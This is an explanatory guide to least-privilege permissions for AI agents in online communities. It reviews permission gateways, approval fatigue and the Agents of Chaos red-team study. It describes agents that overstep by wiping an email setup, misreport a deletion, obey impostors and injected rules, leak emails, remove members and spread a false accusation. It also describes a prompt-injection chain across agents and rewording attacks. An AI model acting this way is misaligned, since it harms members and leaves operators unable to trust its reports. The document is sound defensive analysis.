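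SEAgent was slower and less accurate when it had to handle a conversation with several turns. It clears the agent's context after each request and uses another model to retrieve what the next request needs. With this memory module, average correctness fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, and from 74.39% to 50% on two-tool tasks. One-tool tasks took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83. The rule check took less than 0.01 seconds on average in a separate test, so the memory module accounts for nearly all of the delay.

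Ji and colleagues measured attacks and usefulness on different sets of tasks, so their results don't show how much legitimate work SEAgent would have blocked in AgentDojo while it stopped every attack.

A moderation agent has to time people out because of what strangers write. If staff label members' messages untrusted and timeouts moderately sensitive, SEAgent's rule would block the agent's main job. Staff could have SEAgent prompt a volunteer to approve each timeout, or they could exempt short timeouts and limit how many the agent can issue. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers. A community gateway should refuse such actions, so that a forgotten rule causes inconvenience instead of giving the agent unlimited permission.

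### A budget for borrowed permissions

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa have not yet tested their elastic system in an experiment. Their idea is to charge an agent for each minute that it holds a borrowed permission. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the calculation is:

cost per minute = risk multiplier × total weight of the borrowed permissions

Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The multiplier is 1.5 if the session has one of the three properties in the Rule of Two, and 3 if it has two. The system refuses any request that would add the third property, even if the agent has budget left.

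Suppose a coding agent that has read public posts wants to fix a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to it adds a second property, so holding both permissions uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 240 units if the agent borrows both for 20 minutes. In a simulated example, an agent read first, borrowed write access only when it had a fix, and returned both permissions early. It held write access for six minutes and used 93 units, including the surcharge.

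In a simulated attack, a prompt-injected agent gained read access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, but the system refused the agent's request for a way to publish them. The researchers chose the settings to illustrate the rules, so these numbers aren't evidence of how well the system would protect a real community.

Time limits suit some permissions better than others. An agent with the Ban Members permission could do most of its damage in the first few seconds. For bans and deletions, staff should limit the number of actions and use the time limit only to remove unused grants.

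### Approvals that people stop reading

A volunteer's approval protects members only if the volunteer reads the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Hyrax, a software blog, reports a more worrying test, in which a coding agent asked testers to approve its commands, one of which was dangerous. Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the dangerous command. The share who stopped it was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts.

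If moderators caught mistakes at the same 13.6% rate as programmers, they would stop, on average, fewer than one of the six wrongful bans in the earlier raid example (6 × 0.136 ≈ 0.8). Moderators may be more careful about banning a person than programmers are about running a command, but a volunteer who has just approved 94 correct bans could easily miss more.

Asking for approval less often should help. The gateway can let the agent use timeouts freely and collect proposed bans into one list, with the most doubtful accounts at the top. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans a coding agent proposes, which suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to its separate steps. But a careless click does more harm when it approves a whole list, so the volunteer should have to select the accounts to ban rather than deselect the ones to spare.

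The "Always allow this pattern" button in SEAgent's approval prompt creates a permanent exception. A tired volunteer would be tempted to press it. The community's gateway should offer only one-time approval and leave permanent changes for staff to discuss during the day.

Another program could review the requests instead. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that Anthropic's automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test on 128 scenarios, in which the miss rate was much higher. Such a reviewer could remove obvious mistakes before a volunteer sees the list, but staff shouldn't let it approve bans alone.

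### When no volunteer is awake

A request that nobody answers should be treated as refused. SEAgent's default answer is also to disallow the action, and in Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's simulation, unanswered requests expire after 30 minutes. Refusing by default is safe only if the agent can do something useful in the meantime. The reading community's agent can keep raiders in timeout until morning, so an expired ban request does little harm.

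The support group for people escaping abuse can't wait that long, so its staff can approve a limited set of bans in advance. When a raid begins, a script like the one that pauses invitations gives the agent a 30-minute grant to ban up to 150 accounts that joined within the past hour. The grant then ends unless the script still detects a raid.

The agent must not be able to open or extend this grant, because a message could mislead it about whether a raid is under way. If a rush of legitimate newcomers triggers the script, some of them could lose access overnight, but the cap and the one-hour rule protect established members.

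### Work that doesn't fit a fixed list of permissions

Some jobs need permissions that are hard to predict. For example, a volunteer might ask the administrator's assistant why newcomers stopped posting in September. The cause might be a channel setting, a faulty bot or an argument in the *general* channel. If the assistant has to ask permission before opening each channel, the volunteer may find it quicker to investigate alone.

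Refusing to use extra power can also leave work unfinished. In the follow-up study by Parkinson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no instruction or labels, used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of the tasks but completed only 19.9%. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. The least-privilege instruction raised completion to 32%, partly because it told the model to retry. Clear advice about what to do after a refusal can therefore help a model complete more tasks.

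For the September question, staff could let the assistant read all the public channels and their settings for an hour. This is probably more access than it needs, but the settings are the only part that members can't already read. If the investigation leads to private moderation notes, a volunteer can check them and give the assistant only the relevant fact. This takes longer, but the assistant can still post its findings publicly without having read the notes.

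### Starting broad or starting narrow

Nobody knows exactly what an agent needs before it starts work, and broad access lets it be useful while staff find out. Broad access also avoids the stream of requests that gets people into the habit of clicking "Approve". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly notes that sandboxes, closed-off environments for running an agent, are safe but need new settings for every new capability. For similar reasons, Anthropic advises that Claude Tag works best with generous initial access.

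The plan to reduce access later depends on somebody doing it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a company's analysis of cloud accounts that used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Most of these weren't AI agents, but the people managing them also had to remove access that caused no visible trouble. An unnecessary permission may go unnoticed until someone misuses it, because it doesn't make the agent fail and prompt a complaint the way a missing one does.

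In the expected-loss example, which used invented figures, administrator-level access had an expected loss of up to 100 hours a year, or about 8.3 hours a month. If a volunteer needs ten minutes to consider and grant each missing permission, starting with narrow access loses less time as long as it produces fewer than roughly 50 requests in the first month. The summariser might produce two. A research assistant that works across dozens of systems could produce far more than 50, so a small team of colleagues might reasonably give it broad read access to material they all share.

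In a community that strangers can join, agents should start with few permissions. Staff can reduce the early friction by running the agent for a week in a test server with no real member data and noting which permissions it requests. They should treat these requests as suggestions, since agents often choose more access than a task needs.

After that, staff can use the gateway's log to decide which permanent permissions to add or remove. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a review when an agent has borrowed the same permission in a set share of its recent tasks, and another when it has stopped using a permission it holds permanently. They treat frequent borrowing as evidence that the agent needs a permission, but not that it can safely keep it. If the newcomer helper borrows access to the same public channel every day, staff can make the access permanent. The moderation agent might request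 Ban Members during every raid and still have no reason to hold it between raids.

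## What narrow permissions prevent and what they do not

A gateway can limit the moderation agent to a single approved ban, but it can't stop the agent from timing out the wrong newcomer or posting something false in a channel where it is allowed to post. One way to tell which harms permissions prevent is to look at agents that had far too much access and ask what harm they could still have done with less.

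### Six agents with almost no limits

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break six AI agents (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The agents ran on OpenClaw and took part in two private Discord servers. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6.

Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and a memory that lasted between conversations. It also had unrestricted use of the machine's shell, the program for running commands. Some agents had full administrator rights, and all could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

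This is close to the opposite of least privilege. It also departed from OpenClaw's default settings and security advice, which is not to let several people use one agent or give untrusted people direct access to it through Discord. A public community can't follow the second part of that advice, because its helpdesk assistant is there to talk to strangers.

Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases and five attempts that didn't work out as the researchers expected. One of the eleven cases isn't a failure: Doug teaches Mira to download research papers. The paper calls the person who set up an agent its "owner", which corresponds to the operator here.

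The researchers wanted to show that certain failures can happen, and one example is enough for that. They didn't estimate how often the failures happen. The study covers six agents, two models and one piece of software that was still full of bugs, and the researchers didn't record every failed attempt. Newer models have since replaced both.

The study had no second group of agents with narrow permissions, which is its most important limitation for community owners. The verdicts in the table are therefore the author's judgements, not findings of the study. Each verdict is based on whether the agent could have taken the same steps with only the permissions its role needed, though a determined attacker might have found other steps.

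| What happened | Permission that made it possible | Author's verdict on a narrower set |
|---|---|---|
| An agent wiped its own email setup | Unrestricted shell | Prevented |
| An impostor had an agent erase its memory and instructions | Editing its own files | Erasure prevented, deception not |
| Agents started background jobs with no end | Shell and scheduler | Prevented |
| Two agents kept answering each other | Reading and posting in a shared channel | No difference |
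| An outsider rewrote an agent's rules, and it removed members | Removing members, saving links to memory, sending email | Limited |
| Agents ran errands for strangers | Shell and file access | Limited |
| Agents gave strangers the contents of emails | Reading a whole mailbox | Prevented, unless the agent's job is email |
| An agent spread an accusation | Emailing every contact | Limited |
| An agent published six researchers' names | Posting | No difference |

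### Damage that depended on the shell

Ash wiped its email setup while trying to delete a secret. Shapira, who was not its operator, had given it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash then mentioned in a Discord channel that a secret existed, and she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for other ways and eventually proposed resetting the whole account on its machine. It asked her twice to confirm, then went ahead. Its operator had to reinstall the email software by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

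Ash could not have done this with a tool that could only read and send email. But a permission it lacked also contributed to the damage. An agent that can't delete one message but can run any command has a reason to use the broader permission. The agents in Yang and colleagues' simulated tasks similarly turned to powerful tools when the ordinary ones failed. An operator who narrows an agent's permissions should therefore check that the agent still has working versions of the limited tools its job requires.

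The double confirmation gave no protection because Ash got it from the stranger who wanted the deletion and never asked the operator, who would lose by it. A gateway that accepts approval only from the operator's login would have stopped the reset even if Ash had kept shell access.

Another researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's operator. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that his user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted him as the operator. Ash followed his instructions to erase the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, take a new name and give him administrative access.

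If Ash had been unable to edit those files, the impostor could not have made it erase them, but he could still have asked for anything else the operator was entitled to request. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the operator's user ID in the agent's instructions as a partial remedy. It would be safer for ordinary code to compare the sender's ID with the operator's before the model sees the message, because the check would then work the same way in every channel. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the operator before one succeeded, so passing a few such tests is weak evidence that an agent will resist the next attempt.

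### Loops and background jobs

The researchers also tried four times to trap agents in endless activity. In the first attempt, Ash had to watch its files until they stopped changing. It waited about three minutes, decided they were stable and stopped. In the second, it started two background scripts that would have run forever, and said that the setup was complete. When someone asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly described the waste but left both scripts running.

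In the third attempt, Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare itself with the copy. It realized its mistake after about six minutes. In the fourth attempt, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages. Shapira and colleagues first reported that this exchange went on for at least nine days. In their revised text, they report that it lasted about an hour, after which the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going.

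The correction makes the loop much less alarming. It also shows why it was useful for the team to publish its logs. The *Suggestions* page on the Agents of Chaos website collects proposed corrections with evidence from the Discord and OpenClaw records, and readers can vote on them.

An agent without a shell or a scheduler can't leave jobs running on somebody's machine. Narrow permissions would not have prevented the conversation, though, because the agents needed only to read a channel and post in it. OpenClaw's pause after 20 messages in 60 seconds would catch a fast exchange, but two agents that each post once a minute would produce 120 messages an hour without triggering it. A better rule would stop an agent after, say, five consecutive replies to other agents, until a person joins in.

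### Rules that an outsider could rewrite

One researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" for the Discord server with him. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the document was on a website where the researcher could still edit it. He later added a list of banned members and special days on which Ash was to behave in certain ways.

The first version of the paper reported that Ash readily complied. According to the revised version, Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal, the researcher reworded the instructions, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied every time. A model that refuses half of all harmful instructions therefore gives little protection against someone who keeps rewording them.

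Ash removed several people from the server, including Shapira, and sent Flux manipulative emails meant to get it to shut down. Discord lists Kick Members and Ban Members as separate permissions, so staff could have withheld both without limiting Ash's ability to converse. Narrower permissions would have done less to prevent the emails. An agent that is allowed to write to other agents can try to persuade them to do things, regardless of who gave it the idea.

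Taking away the agent's ability to save notes would have kept the link out of its memory, but would also have made it forget everything else. The operator could instead have the software save a copy of the document when a person approves it, and load only that copy. Later edits on the website would then not affect the agent.

Somebody might have spotted the link in the agent's files, but there was a lot to look through. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) counts 707 edits to the files of three agents over 335 sessions, about two per session. When an agent rewrites its own instructions that often, its operator can't be expected to notice one bad change.

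### Strangers' errands and the operator's email

Doug and Mira did most of what a researcher with no authority over them asked. They listed, created and moved files and used internet services on her behalf, even when the request had no clear purpose and did not benefit their operator. Doug refused another researcher's request to arrange a meeting with its operator, but revealed the operator's private email address in the process.

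With narrower permissions, the strangers would have got much less, but they could still have used up the agents' time at the operator's expense. A member could do the same by having the helpdesk assistant do her homework every evening. The operator needs a daily usage limit for each member, high enough that someone with an honest question never reaches it.

Limiting an agent's permissions won't prevent every failure. In a related test, Shapira sent more than ten emails, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. Anyone who knows an agent's email address can do this, whatever the agent is allowed to do, so the operator has to limit what the mailbox accepts.

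The email disclosures were more serious. A researcher complained to Ash that his messages had gone missing, said he was running out of time and asked for a list. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the contents of nine that didn't concern him. Jarvis managed a fictional person's mailbox, where the researchers had planted a social security number and bank details. It refused to give the number to someone who asked for it directly, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the full emails.

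The helpdesk assistant doesn't need a mailbox to answer questions about a community, so the simple remedy is to give it no mailbox access. An email assistant does need a mailbox, and least privilege alone would leave it with the same access Jarvis had. Applying the requester rule in code would have helped. If the software offers the mailbox tool only when a message comes from the operator's user ID, nobody else can get the agent to read them emails. The same check would have stopped the impostor with the borrowed display name.

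### What the models refused

The five unsuccessful attempts are evidence that a model can prevent harm that its permissions allow. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of an attempt to make it spread harmful instructions to other agents or ignore its safety rules. Ash wouldn't forge the sender's address on an email, however the researcher presented the request.

The most informative of these refusals came from Jarvis, a day after it had disclosed the bank details. The researcher claimed that the account number was wrong and asked Jarvis to correct it in the stored email. Jarvis shared storage with the email server, so it may well have been able to edit the email, but it insisted on using only the proper email tool. Only this refusal prevented the change. An owner relying on the model couldn't have predicted that it would leak the bank details one day and refuse to alter them the next.

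These refusals are still worth having, especially for actions that an agent's role requires. A summariser must be able to post, so only the model's judgement or a check on the text can stop someone from making it post an insult.

### An accusation and six names

Shortly after the two weeks ended, Shapira impersonated Ash's operator and told the agent about a made-up emergency in which a named person was threatening others. She asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed everyone on its mailing list and some other people. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several recipients were asking Shapira about the message.

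A limit on the number of recipients would have reduced the audience. In a community, though, an agent can reach many people without a mailing list. The summariser's limit of ten posts an hour is low enough to stop a flood, but it wouldn't stop a single false accusation in *papers* from reaching 2,000 people.

Ash had also harmed people when no impostor was involved. It published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, then rejected each remedy Ash offered and demanded a larger one. Ash deleted names from its memory, promised to leave the server and stopped answering other people. Its operator ended the episode by telling it to stay.

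Restricting the agent's access to its own memory would have prevented the deletions. No permission setting would have kept the names out of the post, because the agent was allowed to write posts and knew the names. Permissions also cannot make an agent answer members it has decided to ignore.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025, the forum's moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had run an experiment there without permission.

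For about four months, the researchers had used a language model to write more than 1,700 comments, which they posted from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary members. Some were written as if by a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content.

The experiment compared three kinds of comment. The first came from a model that was given only the post it was answering. The second came from a model that was also given guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas. According to the researchers' draft paper, all three kinds earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human commenters.

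The draft was never peer-reviewed, so those ratios may be unreliable. The researchers themselves told the moderators about the deception once they had finished, so it is not in doubt.

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Its ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but at first it defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would take legal action.

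These accounts could read public posts and write comments, which is roughly what the summariser is allowed to do. They couldn't ban anyone, open a private channel or see an email address. An owner applying least privilege might have blocked access to members' posting histories, but even the least successful kind of comment reportedly did three times as well as people's comments.

Other common controls would not have made much difference either. The 1,700 comments were spread over four months and more than a dozen accounts, about 14 a day in total, so no reasonable rate limit would have caught them. The researchers also said that a person had reviewed every comment before it was posted, but human approval protects members only when the reviewer is acting in their interest.

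Disclosure is hard to enforce against someone who intends to deceive. A platform can label accounts that connect as bots, but it can't label a person who pastes in a model's text. Checking everyone's identity would make such deception harder, but many communities shouldn't require it. In the support group for people escaping abuse, anonymity may be what keeps members safe. A more modest approach is to ban undisclosed AI accounts, remove the operator as well as the account when one is found, and make it easy for members to report an account whose life story keeps changing.

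### Narrow agents with a wide combined reach

Suppose the reading community's staff use two agents with very few permissions. A minutes agent reads the staff channel and records decisions in a planning document. The announcer reads the planning document and posts in the announcements channel. To save time, the volunteers have stopped approving announcements about routine changes to the programme.

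On Tuesday, the staff privately discuss Ben's complaint about Thursday's speaker and agree to replace her. The minutes agent records the decision and the reason. The announcer sees a change to the programme and tells 2,000 members that the speaker won't appear because of Ben's complaint.

| | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes agent | Staff channel | Planning document |
| Announcer | Planning document | Announcements channel |
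| The two together | Staff channel and planning document | Planning document and announcements channel |

Two agents can leak information from the staff channel even though neither can both read that channel and post publicly. The leak is possible because the agent that can post publicly can read what the other writes. Nobody has misled either agent, and each request passes the permission check.

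Staff can find such connections by drawing an arrow from every place an agent can read to every place it can write. Information can get from one place to another if a path of arrows leads from one to the other, however many agents are involved. As with Miller and Shapiro's tracing of permissions, a path shows only what might happen, but the absence of a path is reassuring. Drawing places is also easier than examining agents in pairs, because ten agents have 90 possible connections, counting each direction separately, but may share only three or four documents and channels.

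Connections between agents can carry instructions as well as secrets. Suppose the newcomer helper adds common questions to the same planning document, and the minutes agent reads the document to avoid repeating itself. A stranger could ask the helper a question with a hidden instruction in it. The helper copies the question into the document, the minutes agent follows the instruction and adds something from the staff channel, and the announcer publishes it. The helper has no private data and the minutes agent seems to read only what staff write, so each might pass Meta's Rule of Two if staff assessed it alone. Staff should apply the rule to the whole group of connected agents, which in this case has all three properties.

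Similarly, in the *Agents of Chaos* study, an agent called Ash sent another agent the link to its own compromised constitution, although neither the researcher nor the document had told it to. This gave the researcher who controlled the document a possible route to the second agent without approaching it.

Contact between agents can also make them safer. Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file. When Doug saw that Mira had agreed to the same request, it warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira said it would refuse in future. Shapira and colleagues couldn't find this decision in Mira's saved memory, so it may not have lasted.

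Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than it seems. When someone emailed the agents Doug and Mira claiming that an impostor had taken over their operator's Discord account, both correctly dismissed the email, but they had checked by asking that same account. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks for the same reason.

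### Measures for the harms that remain

The rules in this table are suggestions for the reading community, and its staff would have to adjust the numbers.

| Remaining harm | Measure | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Members take an AI account for a person | Disclosure | Every agent has a platform label and a named sponsor. Staff remove anyone who runs a hidden one |
| An agent accuses or exposes someone | Human moderation | A post that names a member, other than the person the agent is answering, waits for a volunteer |
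| Agents answer each other endlessly or run errands | Rate limits | Five replies in a row between agents, and 20 answers a day for each member |
| Connected agents leak or pass on instructions | Checks across agents | No agent that posts publicly reads a document that another agent can edit |
| An agent reports something it hasn't done | Checking the result | Staff look at the channel or the log before they tell a member that the problem is solved |

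The rule about shared documents would have kept Ben's complaint private. A volunteer would copy the change of speaker into a separate document for the announcer, which takes a minute and gives the volunteer a chance to leave out the reason. If a community has too many announcements for that, its gateway could track where text comes from, as SEAgent does, and require a person's approval before another agent publishes anything the minutes agent wrote after reading the staff channel. This would also hold back many harmless sentences, since the gateway can't identify which ones draw on the private discussion.

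Rate limits also need to cover agents as a group, for the same reason that sub-agents should share their parent's allowance. A single hourly total for all the agents in a channel would do this. But if five agents take the same side in an argument, members may still think that the community's opinion has changed, so staff could allow only one agent to answer each question.

Holding every post that names a member for approval would delay some agents' routine work. The newcomer helper, for example, might have to wait before telling someone which volunteer to contact. Staff can exempt their own names to avoid this. They should keep the rule for everyone else, because people have usually read an accusation by the time it is deleted. If an accusation gets through, a volunteer should post a correction in the same channel and tell the person it named, as well as removing the message.

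Members may not want an agent even when they know it is an AI. 404 Media's *Anthropic Exec Forces AI Chatbot on Gay Discord Community, Members Flee* reports on a server for gay gamers whose members voted to restrict Claude to its own channel. Jason Clinton, a moderator and Anthropic executive, overrode the vote. Everyone knew that Claude was an AI, and Clinton had approved its access to the other channels. Members objected because he had done so against their wishes.

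An agent's sponsor shouldn't decide where the agent may go, particularly if the sponsor works for the company that makes it. In the reading community, the five other volunteers could decide instead. If they ask the members to vote, they should say beforehand whether the result is binding.
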